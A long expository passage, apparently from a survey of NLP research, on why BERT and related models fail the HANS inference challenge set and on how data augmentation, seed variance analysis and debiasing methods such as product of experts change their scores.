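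With the added training data, BERT did worst on passives. When the only passives in that data were entailed, BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives. When the only passives were non-entailed, it scored 0% on entailed ones, all of which it had got right before. It seems to have replaced its old heuristic with a new one, giving every passive the label of the passives it was trained on.

The other models transferred less well than BERT on some constructions. ESIM and SPINN both got 100% on subject-object swaps without having trained on them, but only 4% and 2% on non-entailed relative clauses, compared with BERT's 84%. BERT's pretraining is a plausible reason for the difference, though its architecture differs too.

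McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives from a test set that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018. For example, a premise might say that one animal is not nastier than another, while the hypothesis swaps the two animals, so the premise does not entail it. HANS has no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. Training on the HANS-like data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT got all the entailed pairs right before and after. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short pairs gained more because most HANS sentences are short. If so, BERT learned something more general than the templates, but applying it still depended on surface features such as sentence length.

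### Adding a few hundred altered sentences

Thirty thousand pairs may be far more than BERT needs. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried much smaller additions to decide between two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the "missed connection" hypothesis, BERT already extracts the relevant grammar from a sentence, but MultiNLI has too few examples to teach it that the grammar matters for the label. A few added examples of one construction should then help with others. Under the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, pretrained BERT lacks the grammatical information, so it would have to learn each construction separately from many examples.

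They made the new pairs by automatically altering sentences from MultiNLI. The most successful version used an existing hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the new premise. It swapped the subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair neutral. They did not try to keep the sentences natural, and one came out as "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some neutral labels were also doubtful, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

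The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on non-entailed HANS pairs. The first column averages 100 training runs and the second averages 15.

| Non-entailed pairs | MultiNLI alone | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap part as a whole | 28 | 73 |
| Swapped subject and object | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases (overlap part) | 41 | 89 |
| Passives | 1 | 13 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 2 | 50 |

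With 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT also got every subject-object swap right, up from 53% with 101 pairs. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. BERT became less accurate on the entailed overlap pairs, as expected if it stopped labeling every such pair as entailment. The best model was about equally accurate on both labels.

The gains on prepositional phrases support the missed connection hypothesis, because the new pairs taught BERT nothing about that construction. Shuffling the words of MultiNLI sentences and giving them random labels did not help, so BERT needed pairs in which word order mattered grammatically. BERT improved much less on the subsequence part as a whole than on the overlap part.

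Passives are again the exception. Turning sentences into passives helped much less than swapping, even on the passives in HANS, where BERT scored 1% after training on the largest such set. Min, McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to consider word order only when words like "by" are present. They think that representational inadequacy may hold for passives. But BERT got both kinds of passive right in the earlier retraining, when it had 1,000 pairs of each, so it can learn the distinction, though apparently not from other constructions.

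### What a repair reveals

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, had already proposed a general way to interpret such repairs. They take a model that has finished its ordinary training, train it a little more on a small number of examples from the challenge set, and measure its accuracy on both test sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Ordinary test set | Challenge set | Likely explanation |
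|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| No change | No change | The model has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts that the other lacks |

They applied this to the edited MultiNLI pairs of Naik and colleagues, not to HANS. When the hypotheses ended in "and true is true", 100 examples were enough for ESIM to recover over 90% of its lost accuracy without lowering its ordinary score. This suggests that the phrase had mostly exposed a gap in the training data. When the same phrase appeared five times at the end of the premise, neither ESIM nor DA recovered much, though ESIM had lost only 2.5 points.

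A third test, on numerical reasoning, suggests that a model can recover quickly without learning the skill being tested. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from them. In that test, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled neutral. A program with three simple rules scores over 80%. ESIM's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI also fell substantially, which is the third outcome.

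By this scheme, BERT and ESIM show the first outcome on HANS, and DA looks most like the third. The comparison is loose, because McCoy and colleagues used 30,000 examples rather than 100 and mixed them into the training data from the start. HANS, much like the numerical test, also has regular patterns that a model could memorize. The swapped MultiNLI sentences are therefore better evidence about BERT, since they came from a different source than HANS and improved BERT's performance on constructions they did not contain.

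*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa on a dataset whose premises are tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on other examples of the same kind but lowered it on the original test sets.

### Whether HANS is a fair test

We could infer less from a model's low score on HANS if people also did badly on it. McCoy and colleagues gave 200 crowd workers 57 HANS pairs each, along with ten control questions that anyone paying attention should get right, such as whether a sentence entails itself. They excluded the 105 workers who missed any of the control questions. The other 95 averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

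The crowd workers' 76% is well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same kind of workers on MultiNLI. The 76% also comes from a careful minority, who spent 8.9 seconds on each pair, while the discarded workers spent 4.2 seconds. Psychologists had already seen some of this difficulty in an earlier experiment, where some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin.

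People's errors look very different from BERT's, though. The crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, so they answered "entailment" for 75% of the first group and 23% of the second, a difference of 52 points. The BERT model in the original HANS results, averaged over the three parts, answered "entailment" for 97% of the entailed pairs and 88% of the non-entailed pairs, a difference of only about 9 points. The heuristics therefore don't seem to explain the human errors.

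Grammar determines the labels in HANS, whereas labels in other NLI datasets record what typical annotators accept. So 97% may be too high a standard for a model trained on crowd workers' labels, but this difference wouldn't justify labeling nearly every example as entailment.

HANS also differs from MultiNLI in ways other than the failure of the heuristics. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) encountered this in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which predicts a label from the two full sentences, their model receives only the words that the sentences share, with every other word masked. For each possible label, it calculates how probable the complete sentences would be given that label and the shared words, then chooses the label that makes them most probable. This design prevents the shared words alone from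 favouring any label.

This model scored 63.7% on MultiNLI's mismatched development set and 65.6% on the pairs that an overlap-only classifier got wrong, so it showed no sign of relying on overlap. Yet its accuracy on the three parts of HANS was only 50.7%, 57.7% and 53.2%. Asael and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Training sentences often have 20 or 30 words or word pieces, of which only one or two overlap, while HANS sentences are shorter and nearly everything in them overlaps. A model trained on inputs with many masks would therefore get almost none in HANS.

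This result shows that a model can score near 50% on HANS without using the overlap heuristic. It is weaker evidence about models like BERT. Asael and colleagues limit their explanation to their own type of model, which also did much worse than an ordinary classifier on MultiNLI.

Two other findings make it unlikely that unfamiliar sentences fully explain BERT's failure on HANS. Unfamiliar sentences should cause errors on both labels, but almost all of BERT's errors are in the direction that the heuristics predict. And the swapped sentences that improved its HANS score had MultiNLI's vocabulary and style. Those pairs did make complete overlap more familiar, which could have helped by itself, but passive pairs made in the same way also overlap almost completely and helped far less.

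### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed.

The 100 runs performed very similarly on MultiNLI's matched development set. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, every run got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 are probably mislabeled in the dataset.

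On HANS, the runs were also consistent on most entailed pairs, but not on non-entailed pairs. The standard deviation in the last column measures how far a typical run's score is from the mean. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap part as a whole | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – Swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
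| – Prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – Relative clauses | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – Conjunctions | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – Passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence part as a whole | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent part as a whole | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The original HANS paper reported that BERT got 0% on subject-object swaps, which was the bottom of the range, and 16% on the overlap part, which was one standard deviation below the mean. BERT's failure is still real, since even the best run got only 55% on the overlap part and no run did well on passives or the subsequence part.

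With this much variation, comparing single runs is nearly useless on the overlap pairs. If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Averaging five runs of each still leaves a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The 45-point gain from swapped sentences is well above these figures. But chance could partly explain BERT's fall from 39% to 8% on non-entailed conjunctions when the added HANS-like data left them out.

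McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training can end in many solutions that fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that the random seed determines which one a run reaches. They suggest using training data with more varied grammar, or models with stronger built-in biases toward some solutions.

### Why templated pairs rise and fall together

The size of HANS might seem to protect against such swings, since random errors should average out over 30,000 pairs. They do so only if the errors on different pairs are independent. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, show this by splitting the variance of accuracy, which is the square of its standard deviation, into two parts. Let *N* be the number of pairs, and let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets pair *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of these values, so over many runs

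Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) × Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/*N*²) × Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first sum measures how much the answers to individual pairs change from run to run. The second adds up the covariance between every two pairs, which is positive if runs that get one right also tend to get the other right.

Take an invented template with 1,000 pairs, each of which half the runs get right. Var(Cᵢ) is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each pair, and the result depends on the correlation between pairs:

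| Correlation between any two pairs | Single-example part | Covariance part | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00025 | 0 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.02498 | 15.9 points |
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.24975 | 50 points |

Even a weak correlation makes the accuracy ten times as variable, because there are almost 500,000 ways to choose two of the 1,000 pairs, and each combination adds a little covariance. In the last row, a run gets either every pair right or every pair wrong, so the whole template gives no more information than a single pair would.

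Because HANS builds its examples from templates, a run's results on similar pairs can be correlated. If a run has learned to check who did what, it will reject both "The artist mentioned the senators" and "The author thanked the judge" after premises with the roles reversed. If it hasn't, it will probably accept both. If results on the 1,000 swapped pairs were independent, the mean accuracy of 19% would imply a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points between runs, but the standard deviation across the 100 runs was 17 points.

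Zhou and colleagues trained several models ten times each on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The next table shows their results for the smaller BERT, including both parts of the variance. The two middle columns are the square roots of those parts, so their squares add up to the square of the total.

| Test set | Pairs | Standard deviation (points) | Single-example part | Covariance part | Deviation relative to MultiNLI, adjusted for size |
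|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched development | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| SNLI hard subset | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 10.95 |

The adjustment is needed because a larger test set should give more stable scores. Zhou and colleagues divide each test set's standard deviation by MultiNLI's and multiply by the square root of the ratio of that set's size to MultiNLI's. For HANS this is about (1.51 / 0.24) × √(30,000 / 9,815), or 11. The SNLI hard subset comes out slightly below 1, so its smaller size accounts for its larger deviation in raw points. Many people wrote its pairs about many photographs, and these pairs have much less in common than pairs from one template.

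The hard subset is therefore much safer for comparing single runs, but a one-point gain could still be due to the random seed. The difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

The standard deviation of 1.51 points for HANS is smaller than the 12 points above partly because it applies to accuracy on all of HANS. The non-entailed overlap pairs are a sixth of the dataset, so even a 50-point change in accuracy on them moves the total by only about 8 points. Some covariances are also negative and cancel out others. For example, a run that answers "entailment" more often gains accuracy on one half of HANS and loses it on the other. The overall score therefore varies less than its parts and understates how much the runs differ.

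The other pretrained models in the experiment had adjusted deviations between 6.6 and 18.5 on HANS, so BERT is not a special case. ESIM without pretrained word representations had a deviation of only 0.82, but its accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance level on HANS.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the instability by choosing better checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers normally keep the checkpoint that does best on MultiNLI, but MultiNLI accuracy is a poor guide to HANS accuracy. Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on 80% of HANS raised mean accuracy on the remaining 20% from 61.6% to 64.3%, but lowered the standard deviation only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. They recommend that researchers report several runs and give both parts of the variance.

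### Separate basins

The 100 runs settle on more than one solution. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examines where the same models lie on the loss surface. The loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The loss surface can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Training goes downhill and ends in a basin.

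To find out whether two models are in the same basin, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights in different proportions:

mixed weights = α × (weights of model A) + (1 − α) × (weights of model B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from B to A. If the loss on MultiNLI rises along the way, a barrier separates the two models. Grouping the 100 runs by the height of such barriers gave two clusters:

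| | Larger basin | Smaller basin |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 88 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy on MultiNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues found the clusters using only MultiNLI data, so the way they grouped the runs did not create the difference on HANS. Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two basins' means accounts for only about 29% of the variance on these pairs, and most of the rest is within the larger basin.

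The runs in the smaller basin behave more like a model that ignores word order, yet runs that do well on the non-entailed constituent pairs also tend to be in that basin. Juneja and colleagues think that a model has to recognise phrases before it can wrongly treat them as entailed, so a model may score better on the constituent part because it has learned less grammar. If so, a gain on non-entailed pairs is not always progress.

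Longer training may not move a run out of its basin. On a related task, recognising duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues found that as training continued, models near the edge of the worse basin sometimes moved towards the better one, while models near its centre moved deeper into it. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters, so the two basins may be specific to BERT and disappear with more pretraining.

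Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network these runs diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 runs on the non-entailed overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When they joined a good run to a bad one, MultiNLI accuracy barely fell if the join was early, but fell considerably if it was in the last quarter of the network. When they joined two good runs or two bad ones, accuracy barely fell wherever the join was.

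Some similarity in the early layers is expected, since every run began with the same pretrained weights. Still, the result fits the missed connection hypothesis. Good and bad runs seem to extract much the same information from the sentences and to differ mainly in how the last layers use it.

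## Gains from training methods that target known biases

If BERT extracts most of the grammar that HANS tests but often fails to use it, a different training method might help even without new examples. Debiasing methods keep the training data but reduce the influence of pairs that a model can label correctly using a bias alone, so the model learns more from the others. These methods usually raise the score on the test built around the bias they target, but do little for the other test. On HANS, most of the gain seems to come from the model answering "entailment" less often.

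### Product of experts

The most common method is product of experts (PoE), a way of combining models that Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. Several groups applied it to NLI in 2019, among them Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. It works as follows:

1. Researchers pick a bias and build a small bias-only model that can use little else. To target annotation artifacts, they give it only the hypothesis. To target overlap, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it features such as whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
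2. For each training pair, the bias-only model and the main model (BERT, for example) each assign a probability to every label.
3. For each label, the method adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. The loss is −log of the combined probability of the correct label. Training changes the main model's weights to lower this loss, while the bias-only model learns separately from its own.
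5. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

With p_B for the bias-only model, p_M for the main model and p_C for the combination, steps 3 and 4 are

p_C(label) = p_B(label) × p_M(label) / Σ over all labels of (p_B × p_M)

loss = −log p_C(correct label)

In ordinary training, a pair raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p_M(correct), where p_M is the main model's predicted probability. With product of experts (PoE), the increase is proportional to 1 − p_C(correct), where p_C is the combined prediction of the main and bias-only models. If the bias-only model is already confident and right, p_C(correct) is close to 1 and the pair barely changes the main model's score.

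For example, suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is on the beach". The bias-only model assigns 90% to contradiction and 5% to each of the other two labels. Early in training, the main model assigns 40% to contradiction and 30% to each of the others. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, which add up to 0.39. The combined probabilities are therefore 0.36 / 0.39 = 92% for contradiction and 0.015 / 0.39 = 4% each for entailment and neutral.

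If the premise describes a crowded beach, the correct label is contradiction, and the loss is 0.08, compared with 0.92 in ordinary training. If the premise is "The beach is deserted", the correct label is entailment, and the loss is 3.26, compared with 1.20 in ordinary training. The table gives the pull in these two cases and two others.

| Invented example | p_B(correct) | p_M(correct) | p_C(correct) | Ordinary pull | Pull with PoE |
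|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded beach | 90% | 40% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Deserted beach | 5% | 30% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Deserted beach, later in training | 5% | 80% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A hypothesis with no cue | 33% | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the main model already gives the right answer, but training still pushes it strongly toward that answer because its prediction has to outweigh the misleading cue. In the last row, the bias-only model favors no label, so PoE is the same as ordinary training.

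To test the method, He and colleagues planted a bias in SNLI by putting the name of a label at the start of each hypothesis. In training, this label was correct at a chosen rate and random otherwise, while in testing it was always random. At a rate of 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy and PoE models lost at most about 5. If the planted label is correct on every training pair, PoE fails too, because the bias-only model classifies every pair correctly and leaves the main model nothing to learn from.

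A cruder approach is to delete every training pair that the bias-only model gets right. When He and colleagues tried this with a bias-only model based mainly on word overlap, BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, compared with 81.7% for PoE. On HANS, the model trained on the remaining pairs almost never predicted "entailment". Deletion probably taught it to associate high overlap with non-entailment, since most of the remaining high-overlap pairs were not entailments.

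### Focal loss and weak learners

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight that depends only on the bias-only model:

loss = −(1 − p_B(correct))^γ × log p_M(correct)

The setting γ controls how strongly focal loss reduces the weights, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training. At the default of 2, the crowded-beach pair gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and the deserted-beach pair gets 0.95² = 0.90. Focal loss never increases a pair's influence and, unlike PoE, it also reduces the influence of pairs with no cue, for which the bias-only model gives all three labels equal probability. Those pairs get a weight of (2/3)² = 0.44.

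Both methods require someone to name the bias first. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) avoided this by replacing the bias-only model in PoE with a weak learner, a small general-purpose model. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million weights compared with BERT's 110 million, and expected such a small model to learn mainly the easy regularities. They fine-tuned it on the same MultiNLI pairs, with both sentences, and it reached 67% accuracy.

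Among 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, it had labeled 46% "contradiction", and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had labeled 51% "entailment", and in most of these the two sentences shared many words. TinyBERT had therefore learned both well-known biases without either being specified in advance.

The weak learner must not be too capable, though. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million weights, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its accuracy on MultiNLI was 28%. A weak learner of that size labels most of the training pairs correctly, so the main model learns mostly from the few that the weak learner gets wrong, many of which may be mislabelled.

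### Does a gain on one test carry over to the other?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained versions of BERT on MultiNLI to counter each of two biases separately and then both together. They tested each version on the hard subset of MultiNLI's mismatched development set and on HANS. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

| Target of the debiasing | Method | Development-hard | HANS |
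|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis artifacts | PoE | 79.2 (+1.7) | 60.4 (−1.5) |
| Hypothesis artifacts | Focal loss | 78.9 (+1.4) | 60.6 (−1.2) |
| Overlap | PoE | 77.9 (+0.4) | 66.3 (+4.4) |
| Overlap | Focal loss | 77.7 (+0.1) | 69.3 (+7.4) |
| Both | PoE | 78.6 (+1.1) | 68.0 (+6.2) |
| Both | Focal loss | 78.4 (+0.8) | 69.1 (+7.2) |

The drops of 1.5 and 1.2 points on HANS are not evidence of harm, because ordinary BERT's score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over four runs. Overlap debiasing with PoE had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over four runs, and its gain of 4.4 points is more than four times the standard error of the difference between its average and ordinary BERT's.

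The paper reports standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.6 on development-hard. The gain of 1.7 points is therefore probably real, although it seems to come from comparing single runs. The gain of 0.4 could easily be chance. On the original test-hard sets, PoE against hypothesis artifacts gained 0.9 points on matched pairs and 1.1 on mismatched pairs.

The clear gains are all on the test that matches the bias the training method targets. A model can stop relying on hypothesis cues and still rely on overlap as much as before, so a gain on either test alone is weak evidence of better inference in general.

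He and colleagues also trained BERT with a hypothesis-only bias model, but got a different result on HANS. Their scores imply that BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from about 4% to 69%, while its accuracy on entailed ones fell only from 99% to 96%. The best of the 100 ordinary BERT runs got only 55% on the non-entailed pairs. However, He and colleagues trained the debiased model for eight passes over the data and the ordinary one for four, so the longer training may have contributed to the gain. They also don't report how much their scores vary between runs.

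### The cost on easy pairs

On SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested BERT and the older InferSent on the full test set and its hard subset. Hard pairs make up 33.2% of the test set, so the accuracy on easy pairs can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Training | Full test | Hard | Easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 | 95.5 |
| BERT | PoE | 90.1 | 82.2 | 94.1 |
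| BERT | Focal loss | 89.6 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 | 91.9 |
| InferSent | PoE | 80.4 | 73.7 | 83.7 |
| InferSent | Focal loss | 73.5 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

Every gain on the hard pairs came with a loss on the easy ones, and since there are twice as many easy pairs, overall accuracy fell each time. With focal loss, InferSent did about equally well on both subsets, so the cues in the hypothesis no longer gave it an advantage. But it lost 18 points on the easy pairs and gained only 4 on the hard ones. BERT, the stronger model, needed the cues less and lost much less accuracy on the easy pairs.

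BERT with focal loss scores 83.0% on this subset, which is about what a perfect model would score if the earlier estimate of SNLI's wrong labels is right. Further gains on the subset may therefore be weak evidence of better inference.

Training with Sanh and colleagues' weak learner, TinyBERT, did not improve accuracy on MultiNLI's matched test-hard set. Over six runs, ordinary BERT averaged 77.0% and BERT trained with product of experts (PoE) averaged 76.5%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6. On the mismatched set, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.6% with PoE. This is surprising because TinyBERT had picked up the negation cue.

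Adding some of the ordinary loss back in worked better and gave 77.6% on the matched set. They point out that this beats the 76.8% of the earlier PoE model trained against hypothesis artifacts. But their ordinary BERT also scored higher than the earlier one, so the gain over ordinary training was similar, at 0.7 points compared with 0.9 for the earlier model.

### Transfer to other NLI datasets

A debiased model that had learned more about inference should also do better on datasets with different biases. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with two debiasing methods, focal loss and product of experts (PoE), and tested it on twelve other datasets. Neither method helped on the two from MultiNLI, which the researchers expected because MultiNLI's biases resemble SNLI's. Both methods did better than ordinary training on each of the other ten, by an average of 1.2 points for focal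 loss and 1.1 for PoE.

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment on some of these sets with their weak learner. The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points and includes SNLI's hard subset for comparison.

| Test set | PoE, named bias (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | PoE, weak learner (Sanh and colleagues) | The same plus ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
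| SPR (properties of participants in an event) | +2.6 | +4.6 | +2.2 |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| FN+ (replaced words) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| AddOne (an added adjective) | +0.5 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +0.6 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| SNLI hard subset | +1.6 | −3.1 | +0.8 |

Most of the small gains could come from how the researchers chose their settings. For each target dataset, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried seven strengths of debiasing and kept the one that did best on that dataset's development data. Ordinary training had no comparable setting to tune. If all seven strengths were equally good, the best run would still score about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a standard deviation of one point, selection alone could produce a gain of about a point.

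Both groups found larger gains on SciTail and SPR. However, SciTail has only two labels, entailment and neutral, so a model could also improve there by changing how often it answers "entailment".

Tests without tuning on the target data show smaller gains. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI. PoE changed BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 80.2% and RoBERTa's from 84.3% to 84.7%, both within the variation between runs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) tested three earlier methods that don't require the bias to be specified. On GLUE-X, a collection of language tasks with data from unfamiliar sources, their average gains were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

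### Better discrimination or fewer "entailment" answers?

With the weak learner, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. The model may have become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, or just more reluctant to answer "entailment".

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates these possibilities. Suppose a model gives each pair a score for how much it looks like entailment, and answers "entailment" if the score passes a threshold. If the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

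d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels entailment, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels entailment. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(97.7%) = 2.

A model with 84% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of 1, and so does one with 97.7% hits and 84% false alarms. The first is 67% accurate overall and the second 57%, although they differ only in their threshold.

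None of the papers reports d′, so the values below are calculated from their published accuracies. For ordinary BERT in Sanh and colleagues' experiment, d′ = z(98.12%) − z(73.26%) = 2.08 − 0.62 = 1.46. For PoE, it is z(81.13%) − z(43.59%) = 0.88 + 0.16 = 1.04. The PoE model is more accurate overall but seems worse at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment.

| Source | Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Overall | d′ |
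|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | BERT, ordinary | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 | 1.46 |
| Sanh and colleagues | BERT, PoE | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 1.04 |
| Sanh and colleagues | BERT, PoE plus ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 1.38 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, ordinary | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 | 1.47 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, PoE | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 1.41 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, focal loss | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 | 1.24 |
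| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT, ordinary | 99.4 | 5.4 | 52.4 | 0.90 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT, PoE | 94.8 | 32.9 | 63.8 | 1.18 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | RoBERTa, ordinary | 98.5 | 50.5 | 74.5 | 2.18 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | RoBERTa, PoE | 97.1 | 58.9 | 78.0 | 2.12 |

In the first two experiments, every debiased model has a lower d′ than ordinary BERT. If the threshold of Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT had been raised until its false-alarm rate matched PoE's, it should have classified about 90% of the entailed pairs correctly, compared with PoE's 81%. At the best threshold for ordinary BERT, its overall accuracy should have been about 77%. The model trained with the 41-million-weight learner has a d′ of zero, even though it classifies 97% of non-entailed pairs correctly.

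In the August 2026 figures from *UNMASK*, RoBERTa's d′ hardly changed, but BERT's rose from 0.90 to 1.18, so PoE did seem to improve BERT's discrimination. Most of BERT's accuracy gain still came from a shift in its decision threshold. With d′ fixed at 0.90, the lower false-alarm rate alone would have raised overall accuracy from 52.4% to about 62%, and the actual figure was 63.8%.

This BERT result is fragile because ordinary BERT answered "entailment" on nearly everything, and d′ then depends on very few pairs. If ordinary BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs had been 99.8% instead of 99.4%, its d′ would have been 1.27, higher than PoE's.

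The entailed figures for *UNMASK* are also less certain than the others, because they come from subtracting the non-entailed results from the overall ones. They conflict with the paper's statement that nearly all its methods kept entailed accuracy above 97%. If that statement holds for BERT with PoE, d′ rose to at least 1.44.

#### How far to trust the calculation

Averaging over runs lowers d′ when the runs have different thresholds. The debiased models in Sanh and colleagues' experiment varied by about 8 points on entailed pairs, but a rough correction for this raises their d′ only from 1.04 to about 1.09.

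HANS also pools many templates, and a model may in effect use a different threshold for each. But d′ falls in all three parts of HANS, from about 2.6 to 1.2 for overlap, 1.1 to 0.7 for subsequences and 1.6 to 1.1 for constituents. In these more detailed results, ordinary BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs is 99.4% rather than 98.1%, which would make its pooled d′ 1.86 and the fall larger.

The assumption of equal widths matters most. If the scores of non-entailed pairs vary about one and a half times as much as those of entailed pairs, a change of threshold alone would explain the whole difference between Sanh and colleagues' two models, with no loss of discrimination. Ordinary BERT could then reach an overall accuracy of at most about 69% by moving its threshold, rather than 77%. Testing this would require each model's probability of entailment for every HANS pair.

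So it is uncertain whether PoE made this BERT worse at telling the pairs apart, but these figures show no sign of improvement.

### Tuning on the test set

HANS has no agreed development set, so researchers have no obvious data on which to choose settings such as γ. MultiNLI's development data is a poor substitute because debiasing tends to lower accuracy there, and the setting that scores best may be the one with no debiasing.

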